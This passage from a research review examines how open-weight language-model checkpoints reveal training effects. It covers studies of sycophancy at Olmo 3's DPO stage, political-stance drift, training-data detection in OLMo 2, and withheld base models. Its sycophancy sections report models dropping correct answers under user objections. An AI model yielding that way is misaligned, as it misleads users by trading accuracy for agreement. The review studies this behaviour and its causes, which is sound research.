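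| Checkpoint | 11 objections that name no other answer | 6 objections that name a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Final, after RLVR | 33.0 | 94.5 |

The first column is the study's main measure. The rate rose from about 12% to 32% between the SFT and DPO checkpoints and stayed there through reinforcement learning. How often the model switched varied widely with the objection, from 0% to 65% of the time for the SFT checkpoint and from 0% to 92% for the DPO checkpoint.

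The second column comes from extra objections that suggest a specific wrong option. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to these almost every time, so the model was sycophantic before DPO. DPO made it much more likely to abandon an answer when the user offered no replacement. Blank and colleagues say that the extra objections do not affect their findings, which rest on differences between models. For these three checkpoints, however, the second column shows no rise. Several objections also order the model to correct itself, so some of the switching may be ordinary instruction-following.

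### Repeating DPO with different data

Ai2's preference data for this model has three parts. About 125,000 delta-learning pairs match an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint on one part at a time. Training on the GPT-judged pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 21.1%, and training on the delta-learning pairs gave 38.1% (the paper's text says 35%).

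Qwen3 32B itself switches in only 13.6% of these conversations, and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%, so the trained model ended up more sycophantic than either source of its training answers. Geng and colleagues had seen the same kind of overshoot in their test with section headings.

The DPO loss suggests why. If one model C writes every preferred answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

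$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities for the answer. DPO then favours whatever C would write more often than R, even if C seldom writes it. Blank and colleagues reasoned that the trained model's sycophancy should rise with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, the log-ratio of the two sources' own sycophancy rates. The formula strictly concerns answers to the training prompts, so whether it extends to arguments with a user is an empirical question.

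They tested it with 15 same-family pairs of source models, drawn from nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. All the models answered the same prompts. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows three of the pairs in both directions, with log-ratios calculated from the paper's rates.

| Source of preferred answers (own rate, %) | Source of rejected answers (own rate, %) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate (%) |
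|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | +3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | −3.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | +0.5 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | +0.2 | 6.6 |

Reversing the labels on Ai2's original pair cut sycophancy to 0.6%, far below the SFT checkpoint's 12.5%. Because the prompts and answers were the same, this is strong evidence that the direction of the preference matters. But reversing the labels is not a remedy, because the reversed model scored only 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.7% for the original. About a fifth of its answers reached the length limit before giving a letter, but only about half of the rest were right.

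Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so size could be the real cause. The OLMo 2 pair helps test this because its smaller model is more sycophantic, and the trained model's rate was higher when the smaller model wrote the preferred answers. But the last two rows go against the prediction. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring the 14B model's answers nearly doubled the SFT checkpoint's rate. Some other difference between stronger and weaker Qwen models probably contributes too.

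The team also changed the loss while keeping Ai2's full preference dataset. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other losses that contrast preferred and rejected answers all gave rates between 32% and 45%, though two of those models, trained with IPO and APO-Down, often failed to give a readable second answer, so their rates are less reliable. ORPO, whose loss includes the SFT loss, reached 44.1%, about twice the rate of plain SFT, although its learning rate was also somewhat higher. Imitating the preferred answers therefore has some effect by itself, and contrasting them with rejected answers makes the effect considerably larger.

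### Why removing suspicious examples did little

Blank and colleagues found almost no bad training examples that a developer could delete to fix this problem. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs. In those 11, both answers comply with the correction, and the preferred one is simply better written.

On its surface, the dataset rewards accuracy rather than agreement with whatever the user believes. A language-model judge scored every pair for this subtler form of agreement, and the preferred answers showed slightly less of it than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's belief, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time if the belief was true, but only 10.6% of the time if it was false.

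The team next tried a method that examines activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text:

1. Average the activations of the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the sycophancy test, and take the difference. This gives a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
2. For each training pair, take the difference between the SFT checkpoint's activations on the preferred and rejected answers.
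3. Remove the pairs whose difference points most nearly in the direction found in the first step, and repeat DPO on the rest.

In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but here removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. The method requires checkpoints from the start and end of the stage. A different technique selected the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that should most encourage a model to yield to pressure. Training on them raised sycophancy by less than three points compared with training on a random 25,000, and made no difference with Ai2's own DPO settings.

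Results from random subsets of the delta-learning pairs help to explain these failures. The rate was 14.3% after DPO on 10,000 pairs, 17.9% on 20,000, 27.3% on 50,000 and 31.1% on 75,000, which is about the level of Ai2's released DPO checkpoint. If nearly every pair carries a little of the difference between the two Qwen models, removing a small group would have little effect because the remaining pairs would be enough to produce the behaviour. Getting down to 17.9% by deletion would mean discarding about 84% of the delta-learning pairs, and presumably most of their benefit.

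### Tülu 3 becomes less sycophantic

Tülu 3 8B goes through the same three stages, but sycophancy fell across its official checkpoints, from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% at the end. This suggests that a preference stage alone is not enough to cause the rise.

Blank and colleagues then repeated DPO from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, keeping Tülu 3's preference prompts but replacing the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. The sycophancy rate rose to 27.0%, and using Olmo 3's preference dataset instead gave 28.6%. The same starting weights and kind of loss could therefore lower or raise sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers. The cause in Olmo 3 was its preference data combined with a contrastive loss, not simply that it had a DPO stage.

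The rise again depends on the kind of objection. On the six objections that name a wrong answer, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint switched 71.4% of the time, and the model trained on the Qwen answers switched 59.7% of the time. Qwen3 32B also gives in to those objections slightly less often than Qwen3 0.6B (54.0% against 59.1%), so the log-ratio predicts a small fall in switching. "More sycophantic" is therefore too broad a description, because delta-learning data made Tülu 3 more likely to drop its own answer but less likely to accept the user's.

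The study suggests that developers could choose sources with similar sycophancy rates, or let a judge select answers from a large pool, as Tülu 3 did. The second option has a drawback, since Olmo 3 Instruct scored best when Ai2 combined judged pairs with delta-learning pairs. All the trained models in the sycophancy study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in larger models.

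### Following political stances through SFT and preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained their own models to save checkpoints within each stage. They started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. For SFT they used either WildChat, saving the weights every 500 steps, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, saving them every 100 steps.

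Their test has 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. Each checkpoint wrote five free-form answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Averaging these probabilities over the answers gives a stance distribution. The drift in a stance is the change in its average probability between two checkpoints, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.68 is a drift of 0.38. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92%.

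SFT changed stances quickly. On immigration, Llama 3 3B's neutral share rose by 0.38 with WildChat and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share barely moved, while support rose by 0.15. These shifts are consistent with the stances in each dataset, as Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive. Neither dataset is meant to teach political views, so a developer choosing between them for general instruction-following may not notice this difference.

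The team then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the SFT models, using UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, which is fair for most of their results. With UltraFeedback, however, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues examined the preference pairs to find out why preference training usually had so little effect. The preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in tone, style or length. A shared stance largely cancels out in a contrastive loss, as the end marker may have in Zephyr's DPO-only run. So they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it, and trained with the supporting answer preferred in some runs and the opposing answer preferred in others.

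On immigration, DPO moved Llama 3 3B by 0.53 towards support when supportive answers were preferred. With the labels reversed, it moved the model only partway towards opposition, a stance the SFT model rarely took. SimPO moved the model by 0.15 towards support. PPO left the share of support almost unchanged in both directions, which the team attributes to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. Preference training can therefore change political stances, but only if the pairs differ in stance and the algorithm allows the change.

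### Eleven opinion mixtures and five orders of training

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, an October 2026 study led from Kyoto University, controls the opinions in the training data more finely. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built 11 training mixtures, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then used these mixtures to train three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths.

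The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's majority answer, counting only answers that match either group's. A score of 0.5 means the model matches each group equally often. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model scores 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove a preference the model already had. They used SFT to train 11 Llama checkpoints with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then continued training each one along the five paths, varying the mixture in the last stage. They later repeated this with the other two models. The table shows how many of the 11 starting checkpoints remained unbalanced under every final mixture. The amplification figures come from the earlier experiment and are averages for Llama on the party questions.

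| Path | Amplification (points) | Unbalanced: Llama | Unbalanced: Qwen3 | Unbalanced: OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice, when removing a preference) | 13.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

#### Why SFT overwrites a preference and DPO keeps it

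A second round of SFT restored balance from every starting checkpoint, with a final mixture between 40% and 60%. DPO on a balanced mixture left the model close to where it had started. The two losses account for this difference. Consider a question with two possible answers, A and B, where a share $p$ of the examples favour A. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of $p$, whatever it believed before. The DPO loss is lowest when

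$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the last term is zero and the best policy is the reference itself, so balanced pairs leave the old preference unchanged. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.99, a log-ratio of 4.6. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.1, the last term has to be −4.6 to make A and B equally likely, which requires about 61% of the pairs to favour B. The researchers likewise found that checkpoints with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

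The formula also shows how DPO can amplify an imbalance. If the reference model is balanced and 60% of pairs favour A, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 98%, though actual training may stop well short of that.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the SFT learning rate was $2\times10^{-4}$, 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. SFT may overwrite a preference partly because its updates are larger. A comparison in which each method changes the model by the same amount would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of update size.

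#### Why the order of DPO and GRPO matters

GRPO trains a model using differences in reward among its own answers to the same question, and this study sampled eight answers per question. If a model picks the Republican answer 90% of the time, at least one of the eight differs 57% of the time. If it picks that answer 99% of the time, the chance falls to 8%, so there is usually almost no difference in reward for GRPO to use.

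The researchers suggest that order matters because DPO tends to leave a model very confident in one option, so a GRPO stage that follows has less variety to learn from. On the Llama party questions, that order barely amplified the final mixture. When DPO comes last, in their account, its effect stays strong because it learns from fixed pairs that always contain both answers.

A path with low amplification can still leave a model that isn't neutral. In the Llama experiment, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified the new data least but kept the most influence from the starting checkpoint. The results in the table also don't support a general rule about which order is better for removing preferences. Ending with DPO restored balance from every OLMo 2 checkpoint, but for Qwen3 it failed more often than ending with GRPO.

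#### Similar scores with different histories

Two models can have the same final preference but differ in how easily it flips. The researchers tested this on 297 Llama checkpoints trained on the party questions, 99 with two stages and 198 with three. One test added an instruction to ignore the question and give the other party's answer, and another halved the weight changes made in the last stage. The table shows how many Democratic answers flipped to Republican in two-stage models that ended up favouring Democratic answers.

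| Preference after the first stage | Flipped by the instruction | Flipped by halving the last stage's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Models that had started out Republican resisted the instruction best, but much of their new preference disappeared when the researchers halved the last stage's changes. Testing only the final answers would miss this history. Halving the changes requires the weights from before the last stage, so outsiders can't run the same test if the developer releases only the final model.

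#### The multiple-choice setting

For each question, the researchers recorded the option number the model gave the highest probability. This contributes to the amplification, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.6 counts as choosing it every time. Scores based on the full probabilities still showed amplification, but less, especially after SFT. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, agreement followed the training mixture fairly closely.

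The strong amplification also appeared only on questions that the training data had covered in different words. Preferences carried over more weakly to new questions. These models learned mainly to pick survey options, so the results are better evidence about how the training methods interact than about how much an ordinary assistant's politics would change.

### Reconciling the three studies

*Value Drifts* attributes most of a model's political stance to SFT, while the sycophancy study finds the largest change at DPO. Both results make sense given the training data. SFT moves a model towards the typical answer in its examples, so WildChat made models more neutral. A contrastive loss such as DPO's responds to differences between paired answers. UltraFeedback pairs rarely differed in stance, the survey pairs differed only in stance, and the answers in each of Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs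 always came from different models.

Bhatia and colleagues could largely explain the small drift by reading the preference pairs and finding no difference in stance. The same kind of check on Olmo 3's data found no preference for agreement, but sycophancy still rose. A dataset that looks balanced on a trait can evidently still transmit it when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones.

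The survey study found a related effect without any contrastive loss. It used models with known political preferences to answer maths, knowledge and common-sense questions, then trained smaller models on those answers by SFT. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' political preferences, although the training data contained no opinion questions. This fits the modest rise in sycophancy after SFT on the preferred answers, and it means that developers should test the models that write their training data as well as read the data.

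### When a behaviour changed and why

Finding the stage at which Olmo 3 became more sycophantic required only the published weights. An outsider could download the three checkpoints and hold 11,000 short conversations with each. Testing only the final model would give a sycophancy rate of 33% but would not show which stage it came from.

Moving from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint changes both the loss function and the data, so Blank and colleagues had to train dozens more models that varied one or the other to explain the change. They could do this because Ai2 had also released the prompts, preference pairs and training settings. Without these extra models, someone who tested only Olmo 3 might have concluded that DPO causes sycophancy, while someone who tested only Tülu 3 might have concluded that DPO reduces it.

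Checkpoints from the end of each stage can also be too far apart to show when a change happened. In *Value Drifts*, much of the change happened in the first tenth of SFT, which only mid-stage checkpoints could reveal. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT checkpoint gave in to 97.5% of objections that named a wrong answer, but Ai2 had trained it from the Think SFT checkpoint, so this behaviour could have come from either round of SFT or from the base model. Running the two-turn test on the published Think SFT checkpoint would narrow down the source without retraining.

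## OLMo 2, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss: what open and withheld checkpoints allow

The sycophancy study reran Ai2's DPO stage with different data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) went back further, to midtraining, using Ai2's small OLMo 2 1B model to test whether anyone can tell that a model has trained on a particular document. The answer matters for copyright and privacy, and for checking whether a model has seen benchmark questions.

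Earlier tests of methods for detecting training data often compared documents from before and after a model's data cutoff. Such documents also differ in topic and style, so a method could separate them without detecting an effect of training. A fair test needs similar documents, only some of which the model trained on, so the testers must control the training run.

### Rerunning OLMo 2 with different documents

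Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then midtrained it on 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues repeated the midtraining from the published checkpoint at the end of pretraining. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and matched each pair on source, length and how well the starting checkpoint predicted the text. They then picked one document from each pair at random to include in training. The chosen documents made up about 0.1% of the stage's tokens, and almost all of the other data stayed the same and in the same order.

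The team had to run midtraining only once, because Ai2's published model could serve as the control. For each document $d$, they calculated how much its average log-probability per token, $L(d)$, differed between the two models, and then subtracted the same figure for its held-out partner:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{rerun}}(d) - L_{\text{Ai2}}(d), \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}}) - \tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big].$$

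The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, which then trained once on one document from each pair. The average effect was 0.0221, so a single exposure made each token about 2.2% more likely. The document used in training had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

An auditor needs to subtract the partner's gain, or they could conclude that a model had trained on a paper when it had only trained on similar ones. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421, probably because the rerun had trained on many other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.0232.

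The effect is too uneven to show whether most individual documents were used in training. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the team's main test caught 3.8% of those used in training. If an auditor checked 100,000 documents and the model had trained on 200 of them, the test would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the others.

Collections are easier because the variation averages out. The average effect is 0.71 times its standard deviation across pairs, so a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

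$$\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

pairs, or 13 in practice. That figure assumes matched documents and a very good reference model. The table shows what happens with weaker references. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen document from training scores above a randomly chosen held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
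| None, using log-probability alone | 0.519 | – |
| Checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| Ai2's midtraining run with another data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Ai2's midtraining run with the same data order | 0.767 | 13 |

The earlier-stage checkpoint helped somewhat, but a second run on the same data was far better. An outsider could get a model from a second run only if the developer released it or released enough to train one.

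Banaei and colleagues then took both midtrained models through SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR with identical data and settings. To minimise differences between the two models other than midtraining, they post-trained Ai2's model again rather than use the assistant Ai2 had published.

| After | Average effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0.0221 | 0.767 |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 0.731 |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 0.708 |
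| RLVR | 0.0196 | 0.697 |

About 89% of the average effect remained after post-training. SFT reduced the effect and DPO restored most of it, but the effect also varied more between documents after DPO, so detection became harder at every stage. Post-training also changed which documents showed the effect. The correlation between a pair's effect before post-training and after RLVR was only 0.32.

### What the rerun needed besides weights

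The starting weights alone would not have been enough for this experiment.

| Item | What happened in the OLMo 2 rerun |
|---|---|
| Optimiser state (running averages of each weight's gradients) | Ai2 had published it with the starting checkpoint |
| Data and data order | Ai2 had published 576 data files, and the seed and loading code determined their order |
| Configuration | The published file set one loss coefficient to $10^{-5}$, but the code used $10^{-4}$ |
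| Code version | The team used a specific version, which also fixed the coefficient above |
| Random state | The program did not load Ai2's; the team restored its own when it resumed an interrupted run |
| Hardware | The team used 16 GPUs, while Ai2's run used 256 and a different implementation of attention |

The mismatch in the loss coefficient shows why a configuration file doesn't fully document a run. Someone who wrote new training code from that file would have used a penalty ten times too small. The default version of the base model on Hugging Face could also mislead. It matched neither the starting checkpoint nor the end of any of Ai2's three midtraining runs, so the team had to load each checkpoint by its own path or branch name.

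Ai2 had documented post-training less completely. Its logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that is not public, and the logs of its RLVR runs are not public either. The names of those RLVR runs suggest learning rates of $7\times10^{-7}$ and $9\times10^{-7}$, but the published commands set $5\times10^{-7}$, which the team used. The team's SFT also averaged the loss over tokens, whereas Ai2's summed it. The team's assistants are therefore not copies of Ai2's, but neither problem undermines the comparison, because both models received the same treatment.

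Access to the data also let the team check that the test documents were new. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of Ai2's training data and removed 156 candidates that shared long passages with it. They later dropped ten pairs because documents from them appeared in the SFT or DPO data. The team would not have noticed this kind of contamination if the data had been private.

### Exact reproduction, similar results and reuse

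In the strictest sense, a model is reproducible if a rerun ends with identical weights. This is hard to achieve even with every item in the table, because using a different number of GPUs can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Banaei and colleagues matched Ai2's data sequence exactly outside the replaced passages, but they did not match Ai2's arithmetic. They accept that differences in how the two runs were executed could have caused some of the change in unseen documents. Repeating midtraining with no replacements would measure the effect of those differences directly.

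A less demanding standard is that a rerun gives similar results. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from the published SFT checkpoint, with a different data order each time. Ai2's DPO changed the weights by 0.0852% of their overall size, and the reruns changed them by 0.0859% and 0.0855%. The reruns also came within 4% of Ai2's model on a measure of how strongly the weight change affects the outputs. Each run took 8.6 hours on two H100 GPUs.

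Training with a plain DPO recipe from the same SFT checkpoint gave a score about five to six times lower on that second measure. In further tests, most of the gap came from combining the length-normalised loss with a batch size of 128, and the preference data accounted for a factor of about two. Someone who had the right checkpoint but knew only that the model was "trained with DPO" would therefore have produced a noticeably different kind of change.

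These measures summarise a change in billions of numbers, so two models could match on both and still behave differently. The reruns may also have differed from Ai2's run. They took 2,955 steps, while Banaei and colleagues report 2,905 for both Ai2's logged run and their own. At 128 pairs per step, the difference is about 6,400 preference pairs, which suggests the two pipelines filtered the dataset differently.

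Reuse requires even less. Argilla could train Notus from a published SFT checkpoint without being able to recreate that checkpoint. Using Ai2's finished midtraining run as a control is also reuse, but the comparison was meaningful only because the run was so well documented.

### How far each stage moves the weights

Shiromani's main study compares 18 pairs of released checkpoints, each from before and after some training, in the Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr and OLMo 2 families. It asks how much a change in weights affects a model's predictions. Leverage, the measure mentioned above, is

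$$\rho = \frac{\text{KL divergence from a small step in the direction training took}}{\text{average KL divergence from a random step of the same size}}.$$

A leverage of 1 means the direction affects the outputs no more than a random direction does. The "distance moved" below is the size of the change in the weights relative to their starting size.

| Training between the two checkpoints | Pairs | Distance moved | Leverage |
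|---|---|---|---|
| Late base training | 2 | 37–38% | 0.8–1.0 |
| SFT | 2 | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning from the base model) | 5 | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO | 4 | 0.05–0.11% | 410–665 |
| DPO | 5 | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

A stage can have high leverage without changing the model most. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so leverage times distance squared gives a rough measure of the total effect. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, this is $5.7 \times 0.162^2 = 0.150$ for SFT and $6{,}165 \times 0.000884^2 = 0.0048$ for DPO. By this measure, SFT had about 31 times the effect of DPO, although the calculation ignores differences between the starting points and applies a small-step approximation to a large SFT change.

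The ranking also depends on both the type of training and how far it went. In controlled runs on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, leverage fell as SFT or standard DPO continued. When both had moved about 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT, far less than the gap in the table. Leverage therefore varies with the run and the distance moved, so it isn't a constant for the method.

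One practical use is predicting how much of a change somebody can throw away. Suppose a program keeps each weight's change with probability $p$, scales the kept changes up by $1/p$ and discards the rest. The expected damage, relative to the effect of the whole change, is about

$$\frac{1-p}{p\,\rho_{\text{sign}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is leverage measured against the same changes with random signs. For OLMo 2's RLVR stage, $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is 474, so keeping a tenth of the changes should cost 1.9%. The measured cost was 2.0%. For a typical SFT stage, with a value near 3, the formula gives 300%, which means that the method fails.

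To save storage, a developer could keep an approximate RLVR checkpoint as a sparse list of changes from the DPO one, though not if others need the exact weights. End-of-stage weights are cheap to store anyway. At two bytes per weight, a 16-billion-parameter model takes 32 GB, and six stage checkpoints take 192 GB. Adding a full-precision copy of the weights and the optimiser's two running averages takes another 12 bytes per weight, or 192 GB per checkpoint. That becomes expensive for a developer who saves hundreds of checkpoints within a stage.

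### Instella-MoE

The chipmaker AMD published a model of that size in September 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks 6 of 64 small expert networks for each token. AMD released the training code, settings and data mixtures, along with six checkpoints, one from the end of each training stage: pretraining, midtraining, long-document training, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

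Liu and colleagues say the release lets others "reproduce, audit, and extend every stage of MoE model development on AMD platforms". They contrast it with open-weight models whose developers disclose little or only part of their data and recipes, so outsiders cannot check for contamination. The mention of AMD platforms also suggests, but does not establish, a commercial interest, since a working recipe may encourage other developers to buy AMD's chips.

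The DPO stage shows what researchers can learn from such a release. AMD used Ai2's delta-learning pairs from Olmo 3, and at first the DPO model scored below the SFT model, which had not happened when the same recipe was used on a model without experts. The team suspected load balancing, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. Turning it off also let DPO improve the answers without harming reasoning.

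Outsiders can repeat the routing measurement on the published SFT and DPO checkpoints, but they would have to retrain the unsuccessful version because AMD's list includes only the DPO model it kept. Other intermediate models are also missing, including the one between the two parts of long-document training. The GSM8K score fell from 77.1% to 62.8% in the first part, then rose to 81.5% in the second. Anyone comparing the published checkpoints from before and after this training would see only a modest gain.

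The last published stage also combines two steps. AMD first trained an instruction-following specialist from the DPO model, then used on-policy distillation to combine the specialist with the DPO model. The DPO checkpoint is one of the two teachers, so this release partly does what Lambert asked Nvidia to do. The specialist is not among the listed checkpoints, but another team could train one from the DPO checkpoint with the published data. AMD's run took 1,400 steps on 24 GPUs.

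### Checkpoints saved before training finishes

More frequent checkpoints would show such changes, but they can also mislead. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may be worse than a model trained to completion on the same amount of text, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which helps the model converge.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested this during pretraining. It compared models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. All four then received one epoch of SFT on 100,000 examples. The language score below was measured before SFT, and the maths scores are pass@16 on the two easiest levels of MATH.

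| Pretraining | Language tasks | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion tokens, from the longer run | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion tokens, from the longer run | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The checkpoints have similar language scores but very different maths scores after SFT. A researcher who checked only the base models would probably have thought the checkpoints interchangeable. The maths results look noisy, because the longer run scored worse at 40 billion tokens than at 20, but the complete runs scored higher in every comparison.

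Qi and colleagues therefore trained more than 100 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and studied only the final checkpoint of each run. This let them vary choices that a single released pipeline holds fixed, such as how to divide 100,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning. A larger share for SFT gave better results on the maths tasks they trained for, while a larger share for reinforcement learning helped with other kinds of reasoning. They released the models and data. Their approach limited the scale of training, and their largest pretraining runs used 320 billion tokens, less than a tenth of OLMo 2 1B's.

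The objection applies when a mid-stage checkpoint is used in place of a smaller finished model. It applies less to checkpoints from the end of SFT or DPO, which have usually completed their own learning-rate schedules. The end of pretraining is less clear. OLMo 2's midtraining started at a learning rate of $7.4\times10^{-5}$ and lowered it to zero, so the learning rate had apparently not finished decaying at the published checkpoint where midtraining began.

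Mid-stage checkpoints can also reveal forgetting that the final checkpoint hides. At the end of the OLMo 2 rerun, documents from early in midtraining had left about as strong a trace as documents from late in it. Banaei and colleagues compared their run with Ai2's at 24 matching points. Documents from the first 4,000 updates had raised the log-probability by 0.0843 at their peak, but only 21% of that increase survived. For documents after update 20,000, the peak was 0.0217 and 82% survived. The remaining increase was about 0.018 in both cases, because the high early learning rate had left a stronger trace that then had longer to fade. Both models were at the same point in the same learning-rate schedule, so unfinished decay did not bias the comparison.

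### The missing base models of Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss

These studies all depend on having a checkpoint from before the training in question, which some open-weight releases don't include. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 with base models for several sizes but not for the 32-billion-parameter version. In August 2025, OpenAI released two sizes of gpt-oss as finished reasoning models, without their base models.

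People can run and fine-tune these models, but without the base weights they can't measure how post-training changed the weights or test whether a behaviour was already present before post-training. In the sycophancy study, Qwen3 32B sometimes abandoned correct answers, and outsiders can't tell how much of that came from post-training. A smaller Qwen3 base model would offer only a hint. The missing base model also affects fully open models, because Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both learned from preference pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers.

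In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI argued against open release because whole models could be misused. It later published the final weights of gpt-oss, so that argument doesn't explain why it would withhold only the base model. The motives considered here are inferred from what others could do with a base model, not stated by Alibaba or OpenAI.

Competition is a plausible motive for withholding a base model, because releasing it gives rivals a flexible starting point for their post-training. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models less after many epochs of SFT, so a heavily post-trained model may leave a rival less room for improvement. Withholding the base doesn't rule out further improvement, though. In the SimPO study, more preference training substantially improved Meta's finished Llama 3 assistant on a chat benchmark.

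A developer might also want to make its post-training harder to copy. With the base and final weights, anyone can calculate the difference and try adding it to another model built on the same base. Shiromani's results suggest that changes from DPO and reinforcement learning would survive heavy trimming of that difference. Keeping the base private blocks this method, but it doesn't stop rivals from training on the finished model's answers, as Ai2 and AMD did with Qwen3 32B.

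Legal caution may also explain why some developers withhold checkpoints. In the OLMo 2 study, documents used in a training stage were somewhat easier to detect with the checkpoint from before that stage, so a developer that expects disputes over its post-training data has some reason to withhold that checkpoint. The benefit would be modest, since the test was poor at identifying individual documents even with the checkpoint.

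The safety argument for withholding a base model is that it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Withholding it denies people a ready-made model without those safeguards, and may deter some who lack the skill or computing power to make one. But anyone who has the final weights can train them further, including in ways that weaken refusals, and the finished model is easier to use than a base model. Post-training is also unlikely to have erased most of what the base model learned. In OLMo 2, 89% of the average training effect survived, which is some evidence for this, although the figure concerns the probability of ordinary documents and not dangerous abilities. Once the final weights are public, keeping the base model private probably adds only a little protection against misuse, while researchers lose their main point of comparison.

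### TrueBase

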